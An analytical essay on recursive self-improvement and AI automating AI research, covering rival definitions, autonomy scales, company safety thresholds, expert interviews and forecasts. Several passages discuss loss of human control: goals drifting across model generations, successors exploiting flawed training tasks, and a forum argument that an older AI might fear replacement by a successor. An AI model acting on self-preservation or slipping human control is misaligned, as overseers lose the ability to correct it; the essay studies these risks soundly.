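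These measurements also cannot establish that AI can do lab-level research. METR compared the pace of Anthropic's staff working with AI to the company's earlier pace, so it measured what people and AI accomplish together. Finding out whether AI could replace the staff would require comparing them with AI working alone, including on the choice of problems. METR's result also applies mainly to well-specified tasks. The pace of progress on those tasks could easily double while progress on less clearly defined abilities sped up by less.

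The data are weakest on community-level research, because neither the AECI nor the loss record separates a company's own ideas from outside ones. If a university group publishes a better training method and Anthropic's agents implement it in a day, Anthropic's scores rise just as they would if Claude had invented it.

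## The dispute over what counts, 2025–2026

People disagree about what recursive self-improvement means, and therefore about whether the company figures show it. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic set a demanding standard, a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and said that it had not built one. The essay also reported how much of the company's code Claude writes. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article, the term then spread rapidly on social media, where many people probably took it to mean programmers getting a lot of help from AI.

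A researcher named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that such help does not amount to true self-learning. A system capable of that would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would work out the smaller tasks itself. People still decide which part of the code AI should improve. Yang also thinks AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results.

Technical papers have broadened the term in a different way. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Yudkowsky's early writings on "seed AI", where it meant self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. *CARE* (2026) applies it to customer-service agents that review their past work, trace their errors and retrain automatically. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that the term now covers loops that improve prompts, tools or memory without changing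 the model itself. That paper uses the looser sense for its own agents, but counts a gain as self-improvement only when it is measured against a control version.

### A mind that rewrites itself

Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects to calling all AI automation of AI research recursive self-improvement. Lermen reserves the term for what Yudkowsky described in 2008, an AI that rewrites the algorithm it thinks with. Such an AI might notice that its working memory is too small for research and edit it directly. Today's models have no special insight into their own networks, so a model could recognise the same weakness without knowing how to fix it. Like human researchers, it would have to adjust the data, settings and training tasks and see whether the scores go up.

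Lermen thinks direct self-modification would very likely lead to a fast takeoff, because the AI would know what it was changing and would see the effect quickly. Automated research has slower feedback, so its course is harder to predict, though Lermen still expects it to speed up AI development substantially.

An AI that understands how its own preferences are stored may find it easier to preserve its goals. But an automated researcher that trains a new model faces the same alignment problem as a human developer, and the goals could drift further with each generation. The new model might also learn to exploit flaws in training tasks that its less capable predecessor designed.

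A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, considers what recursive self-improvement (RSI) would mean for the older AI. It calls the process "easy" RSI if GPT-5 trains GPT-6 from scratch, and "hard" RSI if GPT-5 makes itself more efficient while keeping exactly the same memories and goals. Only easy RSI produces a separate successor, which the older AI would have reason to fear because a superintelligence with other goals might destroy it along with everyone else. An older AI that cares about surviving should therefore want to help people solve alignment first and slow the race down.

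The post makes the hard form safe by stipulating that the goals don't change. A real self-modifying system's goals might change. EURISKO could edit its own rules, and one of them corrupted the program's scoring. Fear of a successor also requires an AI that values its survival, expects the next model to have different goals and can do something about it. One commenter doubted that these conditions would occur together. The commenter argued that in the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-3 does not seem to recognise any interests of its own, and Agent-4, which has its own goals, is already misaligned when it builds Agent-5.

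*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) disputes the definition. Good's original idea was about feedback in the development of technology, which does not require one program to rewrite its own code. The loop can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as each round's improvements add to the capacity for the next. The equations for a software explosion support this view because they do not require an AI to understand itself. Self-understanding could still matter a great deal by shortening the delay between rounds or making improvements easier to find.

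Lermen accepts much of this. Each generation would still be better at research than the last, and Lermen expects people to lose control eventually in either case. The looser form could also lead to the stricter one, for example if automated researchers discovered architectures that an AI could understand from the inside.

### A matter of degree

Another commenter on the forum post thought that easy and hard RSI are on a continuum. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes most of the code that goes into improving Claude Code. The loop is incomplete because people still take part, but Claude is speeding up its own development. The commenter asked how far out of the loop people would have to be before the process fully counted as RSI. There is no good way to answer this with a sharp definition, because companies hand over their work gradually.

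However, the continuum view makes it easy to overrate each small step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that greater participation by AI does not by itself demonstrate sustained improvement, and that a better component need not make a system better at research in general. The paper reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for AI that does much of the work of generating, testing and installing successive improvements with limited human direction. It argues that anyone who uses the term should specify how much people are still involved and where.

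A gradual rise in AI's share of the work can also lead to a threshold where the whole process behaves differently. In the same equations, once AI does nearly all the work, progress can keep accelerating even with much lower returns to research. Someone who believes in the continuum can therefore still think it matters which side of the threshold a company is on.

### What the "self" is

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly is improving itself. AI agents are copies of the same trained model and tend to converge on the same ideas. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, with each pass adding noise instead of information. On this view, the improvement is in an automated substitute for human judgement on a particular task, and is only as good as that substitute.

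Salvaggio's main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design and run their own studies, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but failed at the research. They made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

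Genewein and colleagues had already explained that they use "self" in a "purely structural way", to mean that the process of improvement acts on itself, and they would accept "recursive auto-improvement" as a name. Their argument does not require a lasting identity or a point of view. They also describe forms of recursive improvement in which AI systems generate better data or divide work among specialised agents. Specialisation might provide some of the variety that Salvaggio finds missing.

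This resolves the philosophical puzzle but not the practical one. In Anthropic's safety experiment, people supplied some of the variety from outside the loop by assigning the agents different directions. The answer also depends on how one defines the "self", since almost no current system qualifies if it means a single model's weights, while Anthropic has been improving itself since its founding if it means a whole company, including its staff.

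### AlphaEvolve on three scales

Several groups have published scales that are meant to replace the single word. Anthropic's has five stages, based on how its own staff work:

1. People write all the code.
2. Chatbots supply short snippets, which people copy into their programs.
3. Coding agents write and edit code, sometimes whole files.
4. Autonomous agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.
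5. Agents build and train the next model, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop".

Chen and colleagues classify the 1,250 papers in their survey along two axes. The first is what the system improves: its behaviour during use (393 papers), its weights through training (340), the evaluator that judges it (318), or the research process itself (139). The other 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The second is who validates the improvement. A person may review every change, an automatic signal may pick the changes while people audit the outcome, or the system may do everything without human review.

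The third scale comes from *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a roadmap that 35 Chinese researchers, some of them from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, posted in September 2026. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that the roadmap examines self-improvement partly because models are becoming more expensive to develop. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises the levels. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Level 3, it also decides what to learn next. At Level 4, it also decides how to adapt after release. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process.

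AlphaEvolve is placed differently on each scale. Chen and colleagues list its method, evolutionary program discovery, under research itself. The other placements in the table follow from the scales' definitions.

| Scale | What it measures | Where AlphaEvolve fits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stages | How much development work people hand over | Between stages 3 and 4 |
| Survey, first axis | What the system improves | The research process, the broadest category |
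| Survey, second axis | Who validates the improvement | The middle row, where people audit an automatic signal |
| Chinese roadmap | Which decisions about improvement AI makes | Level 1, with part of Level 2 |

AlphaEvolve thus looks advanced in the kind of work it does but rather basic in what it decides. It can make thousands of attempts unaided, but people choose what it works on and how to score the result. It devises its own fixes, as at Level 2, but does not diagnose what needs fixing.

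Weston and Foerster offer a fourth opinion. Their table of meanings lists AlphaEvolve with neural architecture search under "algorithm or architecture self-modification", not under recursive self-improvement. The self-modification label fits AlphaEvolve's work on the kernel used to train Gemini, because Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's edits, but not its work in pure mathematics, where the program it changed was not part of AlphaEvolve.

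The scales can also rank systems in an order that has little to do with their effects. STOP would seem to reach Level 5 of the roadmap because it rewrote its own improver, while AlphaEvolve, at Level 1 or 2, saved Google a noticeable amount of computing. The customer-service agents in *CARE* are in the same row as AlphaEvolve on the survey's second axis, because automatic signals drive their training and a separate check controls their release.

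The same label can mean different things on different scales. The roadmap allows people to set the objectives and veto releases at Level 5. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, uses another five-level scale on which Level 5 requires AI to identify the research objectives itself. The model's main contributors rated how autonomously AI had handled each of their development tasks. Only one of their 99 ratings was a 5, and no task's overall rating was above Level 4. They saw much more room for AI autonomy in running the training than in designing it.

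The roadmap places 75.4% of 491 existing papers at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, about 29 papers, at Level 5. The Level 5 papers aim to redesign the improvement process, but their number is little evidence of how well this works. Sustained gains over several generations of models remain an open problem. Chen and colleagues similarly found that closed loops are rare, but they covered only what companies publish, and a single person checked and corrected their automatic classification. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) also proposes distinguishing between optimising one task, improving a system lastingly and improving the means of improvement. Most of AlphaEvolve's results belong to the first category.

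### Interviews with 25 researchers

The choice of definition also affects surveys of expert opinion. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, defining the main terms for them as they came up. They defined ASARA, short for "AI systems for AI R&D automation", as systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. The term's originator had required a system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company, but Field and colleagues chose broader wording to avoid steering participants towards one scenario.

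Their definition of an intelligence explosion was much more demanding. AI develops better AI, which does the same "faster and better than the last time", and beyond some point the process no longer needs people. They described the result as exponential growth, but a process that gets faster every time strictly grows more quickly than that. Participants who agreed that an explosion was possible may therefore have had different kinds of growth in mind.

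Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which models first become very good at coding and then at AI research. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards and when, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent, but they split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments.

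According to the study's summary, 17 of 25 people also expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. Twenty people gave a clear answer to the narrower question of whether companies would release models that can speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the circumstances.

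These proportions can't be applied to AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through related conference workshops. The other ten came from personal contacts, including some made through an AI safety training programme, and from recommendations by earlier participants. People who had thought about automated AI research, and cared enough to discuss it for an hour, were therefore much more likely to be in the sample. Asking participants to suggest people who disagreed with them would have added some variety.

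Eleven of the 25 interviewees worked or had worked at a frontier company, and nine were academics, five of them doctoral students. With groups this small, the difference between them is suggestive at most. The interviews are more useful as a record of informed people's arguments before the acceleration of 2026 than as a poll.

### When a definition creates a duty

AI companies have written some of these definitions into their safety policies, where meeting one obliges them to act. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, has a threshold with two alternatives. The Rundown AI describes the first as replacing the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration of progress due to AI. As Cotra explains, Anthropic meets it when two things are true:

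1. The company observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's public report in August put the speedup below 2. In early November the company wrote in its S-1, the filing required before it could sell shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

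The disagreement is partly about numbers, since METR's estimate that the pace has doubled is very uncertain, and partly about the policy's wording. If AI alone has to double the pace, Anthropic probably falls a little short, because METR attributes most but not all of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic has probably met the test if the pace has to double and AI only has to be a plausible main cause. The policy's terms "observes or expects" and "plausibly" favour this second reading, because they don't require proof. The baseline is also open to dispute, since METR compared recent progress with a period in which AI was already helping somewhat.

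Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The Rundown AI reports plans for security research and detailed logs of how the company develops AI internally, and says Anthropic admits the threshold has been hard to apply.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold for AI self-improvement than Anthropic does, with a harsher consequence. Its "Critical" threshold is fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be sustained progress from one model generation to the next at five times the 2024 speed. A company that had only doubled its speed could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and remain far from OpenAI's. At the Critical level, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has defined adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind has a threshold at the full automation of one of its teams working to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

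Tests of pace and tests of autonomy can give opposite results. Suppose people at a company still choose every problem and approve every result, but AI does the rest so quickly that progress triples. The company passes Anthropic's test of pace, though AI has not replaced its research staff. If AI instead replaces all the researchers but does the same amount of work for the same money, the company's research is fully autonomous, but its models improve no faster than before.

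METR had raised the first possibility in its May review, which criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking substantial acceleration before full automation. A test that measured only speed could miss the second. Testing for speed matters because faster progress leaves less time to examine one model before the next arrives, and testing for autonomy matters because greater autonomy leaves fewer people to notice a problem. The roadmap's levels measure who controls the improvement process, so a Level 5 label gives little information about speed or scale, as The Rundown AI points out.

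### Improvement shared with people

Weston and Foerster reject full autonomy as a goal. They propose "co-improvement", in which developers build AI specifically to do research together with people, from choosing problems and designing benchmarks to running experiments and analysing errors. People would learn from the AI as it improved, and both would get better at research. They aim for "co-superintelligence", in which AI greatly extends what people can do and know.

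Weston and Foerster argue that having people and AI do research together would be safer and faster than removing people. It would be safer because people could steer at every step, whereas a system told to "solve AI" on its own might leave human needs out of its idea of a solution. It would be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things. Weston and Foerster point out that researchers took many wrong turns on the way to past breakthroughs, which often combined new methods with new data, and they expect a good research partner to shorten that search. Models have become good at coding because companies worked hard on it, so Weston and Foerster want the same effort to go into collaboration, with its own benchmarks and training data.

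The argument about safety is the stronger one. People can only steer what they understand, and an AI trained to explain and discuss its research should at least make that research easier to understand. The argument about speed depends on people still adding something. Anthropic's safety experiment gave mixed evidence, since loose human direction helped the agents and detailed instructions did not. By Amdahl's law, any work that people still do also limits the speedup. A professor interviewed by Field and colleagues expected people to become the bottleneck and predicted that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

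Weston and Foerster expect AI to surpass people at AI research eventually, and they accept that successful co-improvement would probably produce a system that can improve itself. They hope that people will have guided it well by then. Their proposal does not limit the pace of research. A laboratory could follow it, with a person involved in every decision, and still double its rate of progress and cross Anthropic's threshold.

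## Matching a laboratory and matching the world's AI researchers

Co-improvement keeps people in the research by design. Lab-level research would replace the researchers at one leading company, and community-level research would replace those in the whole field. No one has demonstrated AI research at either level.

### The milestones in AI 2027

The supplements to the AI 2027 scenario define several milestones in this range. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sets conditions on skill, speed, number and computing power. Its "superhuman coder" finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The company must also be able to run 30 of these agents for each human researcher, using 5% of its computing power. A company with 1,000 researchers could then run 30,000 agents, each doing in a day what would take the best coder a month.

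Coding here includes building and running experiments, but not coming up with them or deciding which matter most. A "superhuman AI researcher" has to meet the same conditions for all of AI research, including coming up with experiments and prioritizing them. A "superintelligent AI researcher" has to lead the best researcher by twice as much, on a logarithmic scale, as the best researcher leads the company's median one. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, the AI's work must be worth 4², or 16, times the best researcher's.

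| Milestone | What the AI does | Guessed speedup of algorithmic progress | Closest of the six forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Implements experiments | 5× | Research execution |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, as well as the company's best researcher | 25× | Lab-level research, and well beyond it |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | All AI research, far better than the best researcher | 250× | Possibly community-level research |
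| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best professional | 2,000× | Broader than any of the six |

The superhuman AI researcher demands much more than lab-level research, which only requires AI to do as much as the present staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland also consider an AI that equals the company's median researcher, and enough copies of it might already sustain the company's pace.

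None of these milestones is defined by comparison with the whole research community. Genewein and colleagues come closer when they describe superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people, but they mean cognitive work in general, not AI research specifically. There is also no separate milestone for unattended successor training. A superhuman coder might manage it, since following a known recipe is mostly implementation, but the definition doesn't require the coder to work for months without help.

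### What a company takes from outside

The difference between the two standards depends on how much a company benefits from the work of outside researchers. The history of a few major advances suggests that it benefits a lot.

Attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, came from academic work on translation. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added it to a recurrent network at the University of Montreal in 2014. Google researchers designed and published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI then used it for its GPT models.

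Mixture of experts divides a network into parts and uses only a few of them for each token, which saves computation. Researchers at MIT and the University of Toronto proposed the idea in 1991, and a Google team applied it to very large language models in 2017.

Reasoning models combine several older ideas. In 1992 Ronald Williams of Northeastern University published the learning rule that Zoph and Le later used for their controller. Google researchers showed in 2022 that large models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. In 2024 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to reason, but kept the details private. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own training method a few months later.

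Companies also correct one another's mistakes. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the faulty rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data in 2020, and DeepMind published the correction in 2022.

An AI that replaced only OpenAI's staff in 2017 could have read about the transformer in other researchers' work. To replace the whole AI research community, it would have had to invent the transformer itself, and before that attention, at a time when attention's main known use was translation.

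New employees bring ideas too. According to Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent*, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by 97%. At those rates, at least 60% of Anthropic's technical staff and about half of OpenAI's joined within the past year. Many come from competitors. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports that a quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over twelve months went to Anthropic. A company that replaced its staff with AI would stop hiring, so the AI would also have to supply the ideas that new employees would have brought. Fewer ideas may be published, too, since DeepMind has tightened its publication rules.

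### A few inventions or many improvements

How much an AI would miss these outside ideas depends on where progress comes from. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without well-known improvements. Most single changes reduced the computation needed by less than half. All the improvements tested, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the transformer, together cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

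Epoch AI drew on these experiments to show that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Extrapolating to the computation used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. The transformer accounted for a factor of 352, DeepMind's corrected rule for 3.7, and everything else for only 2.6. The largest model they trained had only 29 million weights, and they did not test datasets or reinforcement learning.

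Data may be the larger source. Beren argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), from experience and without detailed evidence. An experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested the claim by combining published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. The newest data cut the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and the newest design cut it by a factor of 3.7. These runs were small too, and careful data filtering probably helps small models most. New designs may also have contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure.

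Together, the 2025 design and the 2025 data gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. All of it came from published material, so a company with no ideas of its own could have achieved the same gain.

Data work also suits automation. Ryan Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could test many ways of filtering data by training a model on each filtered dataset and comparing the models.

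Finding the next transformer is harder, partly because a great invention can look modest in a small experiment. For example, Epoch AI notes that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time. A community-level AI would therefore need to think of new ideas and judge which unimpressive-looking ones deserve an expensive test.

### Counting the researchers

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect their fictional company to run the equivalent of 50,000 superhuman AI researchers in 2027. At 30 agents per human researcher, this implies a human research staff of about 1,700. A real company's research staff is harder to estimate from published totals. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* puts OpenAI's staff at about 4,500, with plans for 8,000 by the end of 2026, but this includes all employees. Epoch AI found that 28% of OpenAI's open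 positions were related to sales.

The number of AI researchers worldwide has to be estimated from their output. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024. Then

researchers = publications × authors per publication / publications per author

Assuming that the average publication has four authors and the average author appears on four publications a year, there are about 258,000 researchers. If the average author appears on two, there are twice as many. The publication count omits work that companies keep secret. It also includes two-fifths of all computer science publications, most of which probably have little to do with frontier models, so the table gives a second figure that assumes only a tenth of these researchers do relevant work.

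| Group | Researchers or agents | Speed | Years of research per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading company | 1,700 | 1 | 1,700 |
| The world, counting a tenth | 26,000 | 1 | 26,000 |
| The world, counting everyone | 258,000 | 1 | 258,000 |
| AI 2027's superhuman AI researchers | 50,000 | 30 | 1,500,000 |

The world's researchers thus outnumber the company's by somewhere between 15 and 150 to one, so an AI that only equalled the company's staff would be far from matching the whole community. Yet the superhuman AI researchers would work almost six times as many hours as everyone in the largest estimate combined. If hours were all that mattered, a company could go from matching its own staff to matching the community just by running more copies at higher speed.

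### What copies lose and what they gain

Hours are a poor measure of research, as Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate shows. They guess that making every researcher 30 times as fast would make algorithmic progress only 7 times as fast, because the supply of chips for experiments would stay the same. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best. The product is about 52, which they cut roughly in half, to 26, because most of the agents would be copies of one another.

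That last adjustment is the least certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that the loss of diversity multiplies progress by between about 0.25 and 0.95, and varying the multiplier between those values moves the result from 13 to 50. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher has enough range to replace top researchers with different specialities, but agents with different expertise can still overlook the same idea.

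A shared blind spot is most harmful when progress depends on a rare invention. Suppose 5,000 people work independently, and each has a one in a thousand chance per year of thinking of a particular idea. The chance that at least one of them thinks of it in a given year is more than 99%. Now suppose the researchers are all copies of one model that, because of its training, would never think of 40% of such ideas. The copies will find at most 60% of them, however many the company runs. This hardly matters for routine improvements, because there are plenty of others to find, but it would matter a great deal if the missing 40% included an invention as important as the transformer.

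Companies can reduce the overlap by giving agents different starting directions, as Anthropic did in its safety experiment. They could also mix models from several developers or train some on different data. Human researchers are not fully independent either, since they read the same papers and follow the same trends.

A headcount leaves out some advantages of AI copies. At 30 times human speed, five years of doctoral research would take two months, excluding time spent waiting for experiments. One agent's results can be available to all the others within seconds, while people need months to write, review and read papers. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the agents to put much more thought into each experiment and to stop it as soon as the next one looks more valuable. The agents could also work on theory and other subjects that need few chips.

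These advantages probably matter more in lab-level research, which is largely about improving things that already work. In community-level research, the loss of diversity could outweigh them, though so far only one small experiment and a guess indicate how large that loss would be.

### Mathematics as evidence of creativity

In May 2026 Clark thought that AI had not yet shown transformative creativity. He cited an experiment in which mathematicians had a Gemini model attempt about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. The model produced 13 solutions, and they considered one of them interesting. He also cited Move 37, a famously original move that DeepMind's AlphaGo made in a game of Go in 2016. He found it mildly discouraging that nothing more impressive had replaced it as an example after ten years.

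Much stronger results followed. Later that month an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July a counterexample found with Claude Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximations. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

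It is now hard to argue that AI can only recombine familiar steps, and there is a good case that its ability to do more will carry over to AI research. A long proof requires many decisions that no one scores as they are made, such as which intermediate result to aim for and when to abandon an approach. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) describes an Anthropic employee, not a mathematician, who asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. AI research also has its own checks, since a better training method eventually produces a better model.

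The main counterargument is that people had chosen these problems. Mathematicians spent decades working out which conjectures were worth proving, and AI researchers have no comparable list of future inventions. METR also warns that a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

Failure also matters less when results are easy to check. Fewer than 2% of the attempts in the Gemini experiment succeeded, which is fine when a wrong proof wastes little effort. At that rate, a laboratory that could test only ten ideas at full scale would have an 83% chance of finding nothing. Newer models succeed more often, but checking a direction in AI research can still take months and a great many chips.

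Optimisation problems offer a more direct comparison, because they resemble AI research and have clear scores. METR looked for changes in the pace of public discoveries up to August. It found that discoveries of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and those in mathematics somewhat, but it found no clear change in seven series of optimisation records. In one of these, the time needed to train NanoGPT, AI had contributed five improvements, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

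METR calls this a puzzle and offers several explanations. AI companies may be keeping their best training methods secret, or people may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic has also limited how much its public Fable 5 model helps with building frontier models. The public record could therefore understate what AI achieves inside the companies.

The mathematical results are strong evidence that AI can have the kind of idea an invention needs, but much weaker evidence that it can choose which untested idea deserves a large share of a company's chips. The tests of research decisions at Anthropic and of research proposals at METR measure that ability more directly, and their results are mixed.

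### What would show that AI had reached each form

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) lists observable steps on the way to a superhuman coder. An AI would first complete month-long projects with clear instructions and tests, then work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines. After that, it would work from only a vague description of the goal, and then handle several connected projects at once. Finally, it would do the exact projects that a leading company does, faster and more cheaply than people. All of these steps concern implementation, so an AI could complete them without showing that it can choose what to research.

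Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could automate at equal cost from research that a company has automated. Staff numbers would not settle whether AI had matched a laboratory's research ability, because a company might keep researchers it no longer needs or dismiss people it later finds it needs.

A convincing trial of whether AI can match a laboratory would take the lab's researchers away from their work for a year or more. AI would choose the projects, allocate the chips and decide when a model was ready, and it would still read outside papers as the staff had done. AI would have matched the laboratory if the company's models kept improving at the previous pace for a similar cost. The trial would have to continue after the staff's half-finished ideas ran out, because otherwise AI could succeed by completing their plans.

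To match the world's AI researchers, the AI would also have to do without outside papers. If it kept up with the rest of the world for several years while cut off from all new human work, it would be replacing the research community's ideas as well as the company's. One year would not be enough, because if major inventions arrive at random, once every five years on average, there is an 82% chance that a given year contains none for the AI to match.

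The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that mixture-of-experts transformers appear to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, simply because companies train them with more computation. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models show a constant twofold advantage. An AI could show large gains over an old method without inventing anything, so the trial should compare its methods with the best ones people have at the time.

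A quicker test would use research that has already been done. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest training an AI to predict the most promising breakthroughs of the six months after its training data ends. A model that reliably described important methods using only data from before their publication would be doing part of the research community's work. The test would be easy to spoil, because hints of the answers might slip into the training data. It also depends on researchers publishing what they find, and the leading companies increasingly avoid doing so.

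## What the forecasts predict, and of which form

In May 2026 Clark gave a 30% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2027, and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. He came to this view reluctantly and based it mainly on public information. His essay describes the event in several ways, which don't all refer to the same form.

Clark's opening sentence forecasts "no-human-involved AI R&D". R&D includes choosing problems and having new ideas, so taken literally this is lab-level research. Clark then explains the phrase as a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". This is a weaker claim, because a system could build a successor by following a known recipe, and "could plausibly" describes an ability that may not have been used. Near the end, Clark forecasts that a frontier model can "autonomously train a successor version of itself", which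 is unattended successor training. Clark also writes that AI research "will be end-to-end automated", which could even mean the whole field's research.

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark imagined telling an AI system "Make a better version of yourself" and having it do so with no help. A system could meet that description by repeating the last training run with more chips. But Clark also described a technology that generates its own ideas for improving itself, which is closer to lab-level research.

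Clark's reason for giving only 30% for 2027 also suggests that he is forecasting a demanding form of the event. He thinks AI research needs some creativity and unorthodox insight, which AI had not yet shown in a major way, but training a model with a known recipe needs little of either. If he means unattended training, the main obstacles are reliability over months and the cost of a failed run. Creativity matters a lot if he means lab-level research, but most of the benchmarks in his essay test engineering.

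### The build-system objection

One reply to Clark compares automated routine research to a build system, the software that turns source code into a finished, tested product. A build system saves a lot of work, but running it again does not improve the product. Likewise, an AI that could run a company's standard training process would produce models faster and more conveniently, without making each much better than the last. It would still need the usual chips and training time, and engineers would have to step in when it got stuck on unusual designs.

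According to the same reply, an AI with new ideas might not start runaway improvement, since human researchers also have new ideas and have not started it. The AI would have to be much better than people at finding improvements, given the same computing power for experiments. The date when routine work becomes automatic is a poor guide to when that will happen. Better guides would be the computing power of the largest AI company and the hardware limits on model size, which may mostly disappear between 2028 and 2030.

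The comparison with human researchers assumes that AI would match them in speed and number as well as skill. A company could run far more copies of an AI than it has staff, although the supply of chips limits how much those copies would add. The objection to Clark's date is stronger, because his evidence mostly concerns routine work but his forecast seems to cover new ideas as well.

In his essay, Clark thinks AI research advances mainly by scaling up and fixing what breaks, so new ideas may not matter much. He adds that much research consists of rerunning old experiments with different parameters, which AI can also do, and quotes Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration.

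This answer works as long as the company has more chips or data for the next model. It therefore supports steady progress without people better than it supports runaway progress, which was the main concern in the reply.

Patel (2026) goes further in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, arguing that an AI that excels at well-defined problems is worth more to AI companies than to mathematicians. In Patel's view, mathematicians mainly want concepts and theories, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth comparatively little to them. AI companies want any recipe that trains a better model, whether or not they understand why it works.

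Patel thinks even the transformer may fit this pattern. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, because many had already seen the value of attention. If so, persistence and wide reading might have been enough to find it. But inventions look much more obvious in hindsight, and the example does not show how many equally promising ideas failed.

### What other forecasters expect

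OpenAI's target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) quotes the original goal as a "true automated AI researcher". In September 2026 OpenAI described a system that would work "under human supervision", so people could still set the goals. A target also differs from a forecast because a company can decide not to pursue it. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

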